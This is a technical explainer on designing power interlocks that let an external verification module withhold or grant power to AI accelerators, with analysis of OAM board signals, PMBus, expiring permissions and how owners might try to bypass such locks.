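# Controlling an AI accelerator's power supply from an external verification module

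## The idea of a power interlock and the path of electricity to the chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), together with its memory. It cannot compute without electricity, so a power interlock would control whether it runs by supplying power only while a separate attached device, the verification module, authorises it. The module would check whether an agreement permits the accelerator to run, and its authorisation would expire unless the module renewed it. The interlock would have to keep the accelerator off when the module withholds authorisation or when someone has removed the module. This is difficult because the party being restrained owns the accelerator, the board it sits on and the tools to alter both.

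### Why states might want one

The case for such devices comes from work on agreements between rival states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that states competing over AI are reluctant to restrain their own developers without credible assurance that their rivals will do the same. Close inspection could give that assurance, but it would also expose technical secrets and might speed up the race by spreading them. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether the rules are being followed, but the major powers would struggle to find one they all trust.

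So Petrie and colleagues propose using hardware as the third party. In their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), each accelerator or small group of accelerators shares a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip whose open-source design any party can audit. The processor monitors what enters and leaves the accelerator and signs statements about it, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the model. The enclosure protects the chips from interference. The same hardware can also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update every three months, for example, and would block its accelerator if it missed one. They also describe operating licences that expire. Consent in a power interlock must likewise be renewed, and the accelerator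 is off without it.

The FlexHEG design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts its "interlock" on the data path, where all data and instructions bound for the accelerator must pass through it, and does not depend on controlling power. An interlock there can observe the work closely, but its hardware has to keep up with the traffic, and a modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits a second. A module on the power supply can observe much less. Power consumption gives some indication of the type of work, but a module that only opens and closes the supply cannot tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one without information from elsewhere. Its advantages are that every accelerator needs electricity, whatever its internal design, and that the module never has to touch the data. Software alone would not be enough, because cryptographic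 records can show which program ran but do not stop the owner from running a different one.

A module fitted to existing boards could also arrive sooner than a mechanism built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such mechanisms into the leading accelerator designs, and that it would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But they also point out that an attacker can more easily separate a retrofitted part from the accelerator than a part inside the chip.

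### Covert and overt violators

How strong the lock has to be depends on who wants to break it. A covert violator breaks an agreement only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt violator is willing to be seen breaking it.

Petrie and Aarne connect this difference to the hardware's purpose. If the hardware only verifies compliance with a treaty, the worst adversary is a state that cheats in secret, since a state willing to defy the treaty openly has no need to fool inspectors. A state cheating in secret could still assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the hardware. But a random inspection might find any board they alter, and an intelligence service or a whistleblower might expose the whole programme. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference that an inspector can find, may be enough in this case. Companies cheating on domestic regulation would probably involve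 fewer conspirators; Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees.

Enforcement is harder. A state that has openly abandoned its commitments might deploy thousands of technical experts, look for a weakness and then turn it into a routine for its whole stock of accelerators. Broken seals no longer matter to it. What still counts is how long each bypass takes, how much it costs and how many accelerators it ruins. (A bypass is any change that lets the accelerator run without the module's consent.)

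Stealing a model may require compromising only one device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme may require compromising thousands or millions. If, for illustration, a bypass takes one technician one day per accelerator, bypassing 100,000 accelerators would take about 400 working years of labor, which is very hard to hide. The lock would probably deter a covert violator for that reason, but it would delay an overt violator with 2,000 technicians by only 50 working days.

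A power interlock is an enforcement mechanism, because it is meant to prevent future computing. It therefore needs to stop, or at least usefully delay, an owner who does not care about being detected. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that circumvention should cost most actors more than they gain from it, not that security should be perfect. For a power interlock, this means the cost should exceed the value of the extra computing.

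A power interlock can control only the accelerators that are fitted with one. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list secretly manufacturing and stockpiling chips without the mechanism among the ways to evade a flexHEG regime, and propose countering this with registries, production oversight and intelligence work.

### From the rack to the die

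Where a module could interrupt the power depends on how electricity reaches the chip. The electricity arrives in steps, and at each step the voltage falls and the current rises.

NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual power chain in today's data centres. The site receives medium-voltage alternating current, for example at 35,000 V, and steps it down to about 415 V for the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert this to direct current at about 54 V and pass it to the compute trays, the flat drawers holding the accelerators. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX GB200 rack describes eight power shelves, each with six 5.5 kW supplies, feeding 50 to 51 V to a bus bar, a thick copper conductor that the trays share. The rack draws about 120 kW. Lenovo also uses 50 V shelves for the later GB300 rack.

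At 50 V, a 120 kW rack draws 2,400 A through its bus bar, and rack power is rising towards a megawatt. NVIDIA therefore plans to carry 800 V direct current through the rack to the compute node, where a single 64:1 converter will step it down to about 12 V right beside the GPU. According to TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026), the 800 V power rack is an option for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 platform, with wider use expected in the Rubin Ultra generation that follows. For now, it is still reasonable to assume a supply of around 50 V.

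Inside the tray, the electricity reaches a printed circuit board, a rigid sheet with layers of copper that carries the accelerator and its supporting parts. The block diagram in Texas Instruments' *Hardware accelerator & GPU card/module* shows the typical order of the power components. A hot-swap controller or electronic fuse sits at the input. This protective switch limits the rush of current at start-up and cuts the supply after a fault. A converter then changes the supply to an intermediate voltage, commonly 12 V. Voltage regulators turn that into the low voltages the processor uses, while smaller regulators supply memory, clocks and the board's management controller.

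The largest of these flows is the core supply, which feeds the computing logic. Its current flows from the regulator through broad copper layers in the board and into the package, the sealed unit that holds the die (the piece of silicon that computes) and usually the high-bandwidth memory. Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026) note in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* that each contact between board and package can carry only a limited current, so a large processor may need thousands of them for power alone. The current then reaches the transistors through copper layers in the package and a fine metal grid on the die.

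Accelerator power and current have grown fast. AMD rates its MI350X, a 2025 accelerator that takes a 54 V supply from its baseboard, at 1,000 W, and its MI355X at 1,400 W. In its June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 W for each Rubin GPU in a four-GPU system, compared with 700 W for the older Grace Hopper. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports a higher final rating of 2,300 W. Core voltages have fallen from around 1 V to between 0.6 and 0.8 V. Higher power at lower voltage requires more current, and Zahner and colleagues cite projections of 2,000 A or more by 2028.

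### What a multiphase regulator does

The regulator that produces the core supply is normally a set of "buck" converters working in parallel. In a single buck converter, two transistors connect a coil alternately to the input voltage and to ground, perhaps a million times a second. The coil and some capacitors smooth the pulses into a nearly steady output. Leaving losses aside, the output voltage is the input voltage multiplied by the fraction of time the coil spends connected to the input:

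V_out = D × V_in

Converting 12 V to 0.8 V requires a D of about 0.067, so the coil connects to the input for one fifteenth of each cycle. A controller continually measures the output voltage and adjusts D to keep that voltage steady.

One converter of this kind can carry only tens of amperes. A multiphase regulator therefore divides the load among many converters, called phases, each with its own coil and power stage (a pair of transistors and the circuit that drives them). A single controller runs all the phases and staggers their switching so that their ripples partly cancel. Analog Devices' *Impacts of Transients on AI Accelerator Card Power Delivery* (2023) describes a controller for up to 16 phases, with a peak of about 88 A per phase in an eight-phase design. Sixteen such phases would supply roughly 1,400 A at peak. When the load is light, the controller switches some phases off to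 save energy.

Converting power for a steady load is easier than doing so for AI work, which starts and stops abruptly. Zahner and colleagues report that the current into a GPU can change by 2,000 A or more per microsecond as the GPU goes from idle to full load. The voltage at the die should nevertheless stay within 5 to 10 per cent of its target, a margin of 40 to 80 mV at 0.8 V. Analog Devices tested a 16-phase design with a jump from 40 to 360 A in less than half a microsecond and found minimal overshoot. The accelerator may hang if the voltage sags too far, and may be damaged if it rises too far. A core regulator is thus a fast control system designed for one particular load, and an owner who replaced it would have to match its response to load changes as well as its voltage.

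### Why the last conversion sits beside the chip

The layout of every accelerator board follows from two formulas. The current a load draws is its power divided by the supply voltage, I = P / V. The heat lost in the conductor that feeds it is the square of the current times the conductor's resistance, I²R. Take a load of 1,000 W and a path with a resistance of 0.1 milliohm, one ten-thousandth of an ohm:

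| Supply voltage | Current for 1,000 W | Heat lost in the path | Voltage lost, as a share of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 V | 20 A | 0.04 W | 0.004% |
| 12 V | 83 A | 0.7 W | 0.07% |
| 0.8 V | 1,250 A | 156 W | 16% |

The same piece of copper wastes about 3,900 times as much power at 0.8 V as at 50 V. The voltage loss in the last column is as serious a problem as the heat, since a loss of 16 per cent exceeds the whole tolerance band. A regulator can raise its output to make up for a steady loss, but it cannot react in time to one that appears within a fraction of a microsecond.

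The core of a 1,000 W module draws somewhat less than the 1,250 A in the example, because an accelerator's rated power also covers memory and other circuits. The problem is larger for newer accelerators. An 1,800 W accelerator at 0.8 V would draw 2,250 A, which would produce about 500 W of heat in the same path.

A resistance of 0.1 milliohm is realistic for a regulator beside the package. Zahner and colleagues cite designs that put the regulator directly under the processor, with path resistances of 0.005 to 0.007 milliohm. These are up to 19 times lower than for the sideways route, which implies roughly 0.1 milliohm for that route. Distance also slows the supply's response, because a longer loop of conductor has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. In Zahner and colleagues' simulations, moving the regulator from 50 mm away to below the die cut the loop inductance by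 nearly half. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration*, call it the "cardinal rule of power delivery" that a regulator works better the closer it sits to its load, and they expect regulation to keep moving from the board into the package.

A power interlock can interrupt the input current much more easily than the core current. A switch that interrupts 20 A at 50 V is an ordinary component. With a resistance of one milliohm it would dissipate 0.4 W, and many boards already have something like it in the hot-swap controller. For accelerator cards, Texas Instruments suggests, among others, a transistor with a resistance of 0.92 milliohm. Nine of these in parallel on the core supply would have a combined resistance of about 0.1 milliohm but would still dissipate some 160 W, in the most crowded part of the board.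 A module doesn't need to break the core current anyway, because the regulator is already made of switches and a control wire can keep it off.

Power is easiest to switch off at 50 V, where the current is low, but for the same reason it is also easiest for the owner to replace there. Common power supplies and cables can readily deliver 20 A at 50 V, so someone with access to the board can cheaply restore whatever a module cuts off. Supplying 1,250 A at 0.8 V, steady to within a few hundredths of a volt and from a few millimetres away, requires a regulator engineered for that accelerator.

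## Where a module could hold the power off

A verification module could act on a switch in the board's input supply, the enable signal that turns on the voltage regulators, the power-good and reset signals that control the rest of start-up, or the digital bus that servers use to manage their power supplies. The choice affects which parts a board maker would have to add and what the accelerator does if someone unplugs the module.

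The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has documented the relevant signals for one widely used type of accelerator. Its *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)* base specification 2.0 (draft 0.75, March 2023) covers the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), a 102 by 170 mm card that carries the processor and its regulators. The card plugs into a baseboard through two 688-pin connectors, which carry all its power and signals. According to Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification*, the Gaudi2 accelerator follows an earlier version, OAM 1.1.

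Version 2.0 appears to be the latest. The Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023) page reproduces an August 2024 notice in which the working group reported that activity had fallen since it contributed 2.0, and that new designs were outgrowing the format in power and scale. The format supports up to 1,000 W, which AMD's 1,400 W MI355X exceeds. NVIDIA builds its boards to its own designs, so their signal names and timings will differ. But any board with several supplies needs some equivalent of the OAM signals, because the supplies have to turn on in a fixed order.

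### A switch on the input supply

An OAM card takes nearly all its power from a main supply of 44 to 59.5 V, which can deliver up to 1,000 W. A 3.3 V supply adds at most 10 W and an optional 12 V supply at most 50 W. A module that opens a switch in the main supply therefore removes about 94 per cent of the available power. The other two supplies could run a small management controller but not the processor.

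The hot-swap controller or electronic fuse at a board's input can serve as this switch. In the TPS25990, an electronic fuse from Texas Instruments (2022), an enable pin and a digital command together control the transistor that carries the supply current. The module would hold the enable pin low to keep the transistor off and raise the pin to let current through.

The fuse's digital command defaults to "enabled", and designers usually connect the enable pin to the input supply through a pair of resistors, so the fuse closes by itself once the voltage is high enough. If a module were attached to that pin without other changes, the accelerator would still start even if someone unplugged the module. The board maker would have to rewire the pin so that it stays low until the module raises it.

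A board without a switch for each accelerator needs a new transistor, a circuit to drive it and a way to cool it. The transistor also has to handle short peaks. The OAM specification gives an example in which a card draws twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds and one and a half times its rated power for up to 5 milliseconds. For a 1,000 W card on a 44 V supply, the higher peak is about 45 A, and a switch that treated it as a fault would shut down healthy accelerators. Where one hot-swap controller feeds a whole tray, the module could only turn its accelerators on or off together.

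Opening the switch does not stop the card instantly, because capacitors on its input still hold some energy. If the capacitance is C and the card draws power P, the time for the voltage to fall from V₁ to V₂ is:

t = C × (V₁² − V₂²) / 2P

With 1,000 microfarads of capacitance, a value chosen for illustration, a card drawing 1,000 W would pull its input from 50 V down to 44 V in about 0.3 milliseconds. A card drawing 100 W would take about 3 milliseconds.

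### The regulator's enable signal

A regulator's control chip has an enable pin. The chip starts switching its power stages when the pin's voltage rises above a threshold, and stops when the voltage falls. The pin carries almost no current, so an ordinary signal wire can control it.

Intel's *Voltage Regulator-Down (VRD) 11.0 Processor Power Delivery Design Guidelines* (2006), written for desktop processors, describe this behaviour in unusual detail. The threshold is typically 0.85 V, and a gap of about 0.1 V between the on and off levels prevents noise from toggling the regulator. After the pin goes high, the controller waits 1 to 5 milliseconds and gradually raises its output to 1.1 V. It then reads a code from the processor that sets the final voltage, moves to that voltage and raises a ready signal. The longest permitted times for these steps add up to 18.5 milliseconds. When the pin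 goes low, the regulator drops its ready signal and its output enters a high-impedance state, neither supplying nor drawing current.

Intel's guidelines also call for a resistor that pulls the enable pin up to a supply voltage. This suits a desktop computer, where the processor should start whenever its power is present. An interlock needs the opposite default, because with this resistor the regulator would start even with nothing attached to the pin.

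On an OAM card, the regulators use a signal named HOST_PWRGD ("host power good") as their enable signal. The baseboard raises it once the card's input supplies are stable. It is a 3.3 V signal, so it counts as high above about 2.3 V and low below about 1 V. The Open Compute Project lists pull-up resistors for some other pins, such as those that encode the card's position, but no pull-up or pull-down resistor for HOST_PWRGD, so the effect of leaving the pin unconnected would depend on how the manufacturer had built the card.

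A board maker could add the interlock with a logic gate and a resistor. The gate would raise HOST_PWRGD only when the baseboard's own power-good signal and the module's consent signal are both high:

HOST_PWRGD = (baseboard supplies good) AND (consent)

The baseboard's signal must stay in the formula because the card's regulators should not start on an unstable input. A resistor from the consent wire to ground keeps that wire low when nothing drives it. The gate drives HOST_PWRGD firmly low, so a weak pull-up on the card would not raise it. These parts cost a few cents, and one verification module could serve all eight cards on a typical baseboard, with one gate per card.

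The accelerator card needs no changes, so the lock is quick to deploy on new baseboards, but the card would also start normally in an unmodified baseboard. Retrofitting existing servers takes more work. An adapter between card and baseboard would have to pass more than 250 pairs of high-speed data wires, through connectors rated for up to 112 gigabits a second, without weakening their signals too much. Altering the baseboard would probably be easier, because a technician would have to interrupt only one wire per card.

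### Power-good and reset signals

During start-up, each regulator or board raises a power-good signal when its voltages are within limits, and the next stage starts only after that. HOST_PWRGD is both the baseboard's power-good signal and the card's enable signal. Once the card's own regulators have settled, the card raises a second signal, MODULE_PWRGD. At least 100 milliseconds later, the baseboard releases PERST#, the PCIe reset signal. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators. A reset signal holds a chip's logic in a fixed starting state until it is released. The "#" means that the signal is active when its voltage is low.

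A verification module could interrupt this chain after the regulators have started. If it kept MODULE_PWRGD from reaching the baseboard, the baseboard would never release the reset. The module could also hold PERST# low directly. Either way, a board maker would need another gate and resistor, and the gate would respond within nanoseconds.

Whether the accelerator stays in reset after someone removes the module depends on how the module connects to the reset wire, PERST#. If the reset can only be released through the module's gate, a resistor to ground will keep the accelerator in reset. A circuit in which the baseboard still drives PERST# and the module pulls it low when consent lapses would be simpler and need fewer alterations, but unplugging the module would release the accelerator. The same applies to the enable signal, so an interlock has to be wired in series with the original signal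 rather than in parallel.

OAM also has a signal for complete shutdown, THERMTRIP#. When a card overheats dangerously, it pulls this signal low, shuts down all its onboard supplies, and keeps the signal low until the baseboard has cycled the input power. The baseboard should respond by turning off the card's clocks and all its input supplies. A verification module could trigger the baseboard's response by pulling the same wire low, perhaps with very few added components. But because the wire is low only in an emergency, an accelerator with no module attached would run as usual. Two other OAM signals, PWRBRK# and PWRRDT#, make the card reduce its power but do not turn it off.

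### Commands over a management bus

A module could also control the regulators digitally. The usual protocol for this is PMBus (Power Management Bus). Lakkas's *A PMBus™ Primer* describes it as a standard for managing many kinds of power equipment, from rack power supplies to hot-swap controllers and the regulators beside a processor. PMBus runs over SMBus, a simple two-wire connection, according to Electronic Design's *PMBus Defines Standard For Digital Control Of Power Management Subsystems*. In a server, the commands normally come from the baseboard management controller, a small computer that monitors the machine independently of its main processor.

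To turn a regulator on or off, the module would send it the OPERATION command. The message is four bytes long, including an error check, and each byte takes nine clock cycles. Sending it therefore takes about 36 microseconds at 1 MHz, the maximum clock speed for messages to a regulator from Texas Instruments (2024). When told to turn off, the regulator stops at once or ramps down after a delay, depending on its settings. The module can also read the regulator's status to confirm that its output is off, which a plain enable wire does not allow.

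In the System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus Power System Mgt Protocol Specification* (2015), a regulator that turns off stops delivering energy to its output, but its control circuit stays active and responds to the bus, so another command can turn it back on. A regulator also needs no regular messages to stay on. If the module stops communicating after sending an "on" command, the regulator keeps its last setting.

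The start-up state depends on the regulator's memory. When its control circuit receives power, it loads any values fixed in the chip, then values set by the wiring of its pins, then those in up to two permanent memories. Each set overwrites the one before, and bus commands overwrite them all. A board maker could store "off" as the start-up value on devices that allow it. For example, Microchip's *PMBus Commands* documents a command that saves a regulator's current settings as its new power-up defaults. But anyone who can write to the bus can usually save "on" the same way.

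Write protection does not solve this. Microchip describes it as a guard against accidental changes. The TPS546C25 regulator has a stronger setting that blocks all further writes until someone cycles the power (Texas Instruments, 2024), but an owner who controls the server can do that at any time.

The bus can also undermine an interlock on the enable pin. Many regulators, such as the TPSM8D6C24 (Texas Instruments, 2021), can be set to respond to the pin, to a bus command or to both. On the related TPSM8D6B24, the pin can switch off power conversion only if the regulator is set to respond to it (Texas Instruments, 2022). Somebody with access to the bus might therefore set the regulator to ignore the pin, without touching the interlock's wiring. A board maker who relies on the enable signal has to choose regulators without this option or prevent others from accessing the bus.

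Researchers at the University of Birmingham showed that a flaw in the management controller of a Supermicro server board could let a remote attacker reach the PMBus lines and send harmful voltage commands to the processor's power supplies. In response, the System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023) acknowledged that PMBus had relied on the security of its controllers since 2005, and announced that version 1.5 would let designers authenticate devices, restrict write commands and require cryptographic proof that a command came from an authorised sender.

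Such authentication would suit a verification module because the regulator could then accept "on" commands only from the module. It is unclear how widely available this authentication is. The Texas Instruments (2024) datasheet for the TPS546C25 declares compliance with version 1.5, but the System Management Interface Forum's *Current Specifications* page still lists 1.4 as the published version. A regulator can also comply with 1.5 without including the security functions, which are optional.

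An external module may also be unable to reach the regulators on a finished accelerator. The management bus on the card's connector leads to the card's own controller, which exposes only the functions its manufacturer chooses. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, proposes a minimum set of functions for add-in accelerator cards. The only controls in that set are a power cap, a reset and a reset to default settings, with no command to turn off the core supply. A module that depended on the management bus would probably need new firmware from the accelerator's manufacturer.

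### Starting an OAM card with an interlock

Suppose a baseboard has the gate described above on HOST_PWRGD, with a resistor that keeps the consent wire low by default. The verification module draws its own power from a supply that comes on before the accelerator's, because otherwise it could never give consent. With consent, start-up then runs as follows:

1. The baseboard brings the card's input supplies within limits and raises its own power-good signal.
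2. The module confirms that its consent is still valid and raises the consent wire. Both inputs of the gate are now high, so HOST_PWRGD goes high too.
3. The card's regulators start. As their voltages rise, the baseboard's reference clocks begin to run.
4. When all its voltages are within limits, the card raises MODULE_PWRGD.
5. After at least 100 milliseconds, the baseboard releases PERST#. It releases the optional warm reset at the same time or later, and the accelerator can begin to load its firmware.

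If the module does not authorize power-up, the baseboard still completes the first step, but HOST_PWRGD stays low. The regulators do not start, the card never raises MODULE_PWRGD, and the baseboard keeps PERST# low. The input pins carry 48 V, but the core supply is at zero. The baseboard still detects the card because two of the card's pins connect to ground through resistors, so the server registers the card as present but unpowered.

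A voltage on a signal pin can push current into an unpowered chip through the pin's protection circuits, and may damage the chip. The Open Compute Project therefore advises baseboards to leave most of the card's signal inputs undriven until MODULE_PWRGD goes high. That normally takes a fraction of a second, but an interlock might hold the power off for weeks, and the baseboard would have to leave those inputs undriven throughout.

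Server software may need adjusting too. Blocker and colleagues expect a card to be ready for management within 60 seconds of power-on. If the module must first get consent from a distant authority, the server might record a healthy accelerator as faulty.

With no module attached, the resistor holds the consent wire low, and the sequence stops at the same point as when an attached module withholds consent. The accelerator behaves identically in both cases, so an inspector or a monitoring system would need some other way to tell a missing module from one that is withholding consent.

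### Why the default must be off

If the accelerator ran by default and the module had to act to stop it, the easiest bypass would be to unplug the module. Cutting the module's power or blocking its messages would work equally well. If the accelerator instead stays off until the module authorizes power, an owner gains nothing by removing the module and has to fake its authorization signal or supply the power by another route.

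The default also matters at every start-up, because a regulator that starts on its own could power the accelerator before the module has booted and checked its authorisation. The hardware also has to enforce the expiry of consent, or a module that crashed with its consent wire high would leave the accelerator on indefinitely. A common remedy is a watchdog, a small timer that keeps the wire high only while it receives regular pulses from the module's software. The watchdog also determines how soon a running job loses power after consent lapses.

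A drawback of this arrangement is that every module fault stops a working accelerator. If 1% of modules failed each year, an owner with 100,000 accelerators, each with its own module, would lose the use of about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day, until someone replaced the modules. This seems tolerable, since large operators already replace failed parts daily, but they would steadily press for spare modules and emergency overrides. An override that turns the accelerator on without a valid authorisation is a bypass, and the parties to an agreement would have to decide in advance who may use it.

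### Reset and loss of power

An OAM card has all its supplies running but its processor in reset between MODULE_PWRGD and the release of PERST#. This interval lasts at least 100 milliseconds in every normal start-up, and the accelerator does not compute during it. A module that controls only the reset would extend the interval until it authorizes the processor to run.

Controlling only the processor's reset is weaker than removing its power. With reset control, the core supply is already running, and the owner only has to change the voltage on a signal wire. If the module instead keeps the regulators off, an owner who cannot restore the enable signal has to find another source for the core current, and the core supply is the hardest part to replace. On an ordinary board the enable wire is as accessible as the reset wire, so the practical difference is small. The difference grows if the designer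 protects the regulators and their control wires, because then no current reaches the processor.

A reset may also leave parts of the chip working. PERST# is the PCIe reset signal, and the manufacturer decides how much of the processor it stops. For instance, an OAM card has a debug port for reading registers and memory. Whether that port works during a reset depends on the chip, but it cannot work without power.

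Cutting the power is also easier to check from outside than holding the chip in reset. A chip in reset still draws some leakage current, and its regulators and memory draw more, so it is hard to tell from a meter on the card's input whether the card is in reset or idle. With the regulators off, the reading falls close to zero. However, a reset stresses the hardware less and is quicker to reverse, because the supplies don't have to restart in sequence.

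### Server chips that already hold processors in reset

Server makers already use separate security chips that delay start-up until a check succeeds. In Microsoft's Project Cerberus, a security microcontroller sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores its firmware, the low-level software the processor runs first. At power-on, the microcontroller holds the processor in reset, checks the firmware's digital signature and releases the reset only if the signature is valid. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience works similarly, using a programmable logic chip to check the firmware of both the main processor and the management controller. If the chip finds a corrupted copy, it can restore a good one before the server starts.

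The Open Compute Project's *Server* project has made such hardware removable. Its Data Center Secure Control Module puts a server's management and security components on a separate board that attaches through a standard connector. This physical design is close to what an external verification module would need.

These designs, however, protect the owner of a server from other people, such as an attacker who has planted malicious firmware over the network, a dishonest employee or someone who tampered with the machine before delivery. That owner wants the check to work and has no reason to wire around it, whereas in a power interlock the owner is the adversary. Cerberus and its relatives are good evidence that a separate chip can control start-up reliably across large fleets of servers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could withstand a determined owner with a soldering iron.

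The checks also run in the wrong direction. In the scheme of Blocker and colleagues, the server's management controller authenticates the accelerator and requests a report of its firmware. An accelerator built for an interlock would have to authenticate the verification module before starting, and the OAM start-up sequence has no step for that. HOST_PWRGD is a plain voltage, and the card responds to it the same way whatever its source.

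For an existing board, the enable signal is probably the best of the four control points. It removes the core supply with very few added parts, and a resistor can make it default to off. An input switch removes more of the power, but it needs larger components, and an owner can more easily replace the supply it switches. The management bus could become the strongest option if voltage regulators accepted only authenticated commands and turned off when those commands stopped arriving.

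| Control point | Parts to add to an existing board | Time to take effect | State with the module unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input supply switch | None or a few resistors if each accelerator has a controllable switch; otherwise a power transistor, driver and cooling | About 0.3 ms at full load in the example above; longer at light load | Usually on; off if the board maker rewires the enable pin |
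| Regulator enable signal | One logic gate and one resistor per accelerator | Typically under 1 ms, unless the regulator's settings add a delay | On in Intel's 2006 design; unspecified for OAM; off with the added gate and resistor |
| Power-good or reset signal | One logic gate and one resistor per accelerator | Nanoseconds for the gate; the chip keeps its power | In reset if the module is in series with the signal; running if it only pulls the wire low |
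| PMBus command | A bus connection, and often new firmware or regulators | About 36 µs for the message at 1 MHz, plus any shutdown delay | Last setting until the power cycles, then the stored default, which is often on |

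## Withdrawing consent from a running accelerator

A verification module could stop a running accelerator when it receives an order to stop, or when a new permission doesn't arrive in time. The second method is stronger because an owner could block an order as easily as unplug the module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls this method a deadman's switch, in which the authority withdraws consent by not renewing it.

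### How a permission runs out

The scheme comes from proposals for offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it holds a valid digital licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, proposed a security module on each data-centre chip that would block the chip unless its licence key was periodically renewed.

Petrie (2024) describes a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its firmware. The chip also rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than the last one it used, so the owner cannot use a licence twice. The chip then adds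 the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs, and halts when the meter reaches zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.7 GHz just under seven days.

An external module cannot count the accelerator's clock cycles without trusting the accelerator to report them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists other quantities that a licence could limit, including elapsed time and energy. A module on the power supply can measure both itself. Energy follows the amount of computing more closely than time does, since a 1.4 kW accelerator uses 33.6 kWh a day at full power and much less when idle. However, an owner could make an energy allowance last longer by running the accelerator slowly, and the authority would not know when the allowance would run out.

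Elapsed time gives a fixed deadline, so it is probably the better choice for an interlock. The module then needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down, and preferably a second clock to compare it with. Petrie suggests in the 2024 design that a chip should lose the rest of its allowance if its meters disagree.

The owner might also try to replay an old permission. To prevent this, the module can generate a random number for each request and accept only a signed reply that contains it. Petrie's 2025 design works like this, and sets the allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip needs no permanent record of past permissions. But a chip that loses power also loses its permission. After a brief power failure, an owner with 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 new permissions, and could not restart any of them if the network were also down. A small battery in an external module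 would let it keep track of the remaining allowance through such a failure.

### Short and long permissions

A module cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, because no new permission arrives in either case. If the accelerators must keep running through a three-day outage, they will also run for at least three days after a refusal.

Suppose each module requests a renewal when half its time is left, and each renewal resets the count to its full length. For 100,000 modules, the choice of length then works out as follows:

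| Length of permission | A refusal takes effect after | Outage that every module survives | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 28.8 million |
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 200,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 3.5 days | about 29,000 |
| 90 days | 45 to 90 days | 45 days | about 2,200 |

The delay matters because a large cluster can do a lot of computation before it stops. If each of the 100,000 accelerators sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster performs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a day and 6 × 10²⁵ in a week. For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold Ansari (2026) discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. With one-day permissions, a refusal would stop this cluster just before it reached that threshold.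 With 90-day permissions, the owner could finish a large training run first. An overt violator could also use the remaining time to prepare a bypass without losing any computing time.

Petrie's 2025 paper suggests permissions that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Carrying the data by hand is practical because, if a permission takes up 200 bytes, 100,000 of them would fit into 20 MB. The random numbers have to travel the other way first, so a courier would need to make a round trip. This is feasible if permissions last several days, but not if they last ten minutes.

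Owners could undermine any of these lengths by stockpiling permissions. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, and he suggests that regulators demand proof that the owner has used the old ones before issuing more. Resetting the count, as in the table, prevents stockpiling because the module never holds more than one full period, however many permissions it receives.

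A period of one day to one week seems most sensible for an agreement between states. It is short compared with a large training run but long enough to repair most network faults. The parties could shorten it during a crisis, because the length is a number in the signed message.

### Cutting the power with and without a warning

When the consent wire goes low, the regulators stop within about a millisecond, and the accelerator loses everything in its memory. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so losing one stops all of them. The operators then restart the job from the last checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's working data on permanent storage. If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt cut destroys 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 accelerator-hours for a job on 100,000 accelerators.

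A short warning avoids most of this loss. The weights and optimiser data for a model in training commonly take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters. A storage system that accepts 200 GB per second would save that in 70 seconds. The module could report its remaining time to the server, and the job's software could save a final checkpoint a few minutes before the end. On an OAM card, the module could then use one of the existing power-reduction signals to lower the load before it turns the regulators off.

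The module must cut power without waiting for the server to confirm that it has saved its work, because the owner could withhold the confirmation. As long as the module enforces the original deadline, the warning weakens security very little. An owner whose job saves regular checkpoints would lose little even in an abrupt cut. The owner could use the warning to save a model and continue training it on accelerators outside the agreement, but the last regular checkpoint would work nearly as well.

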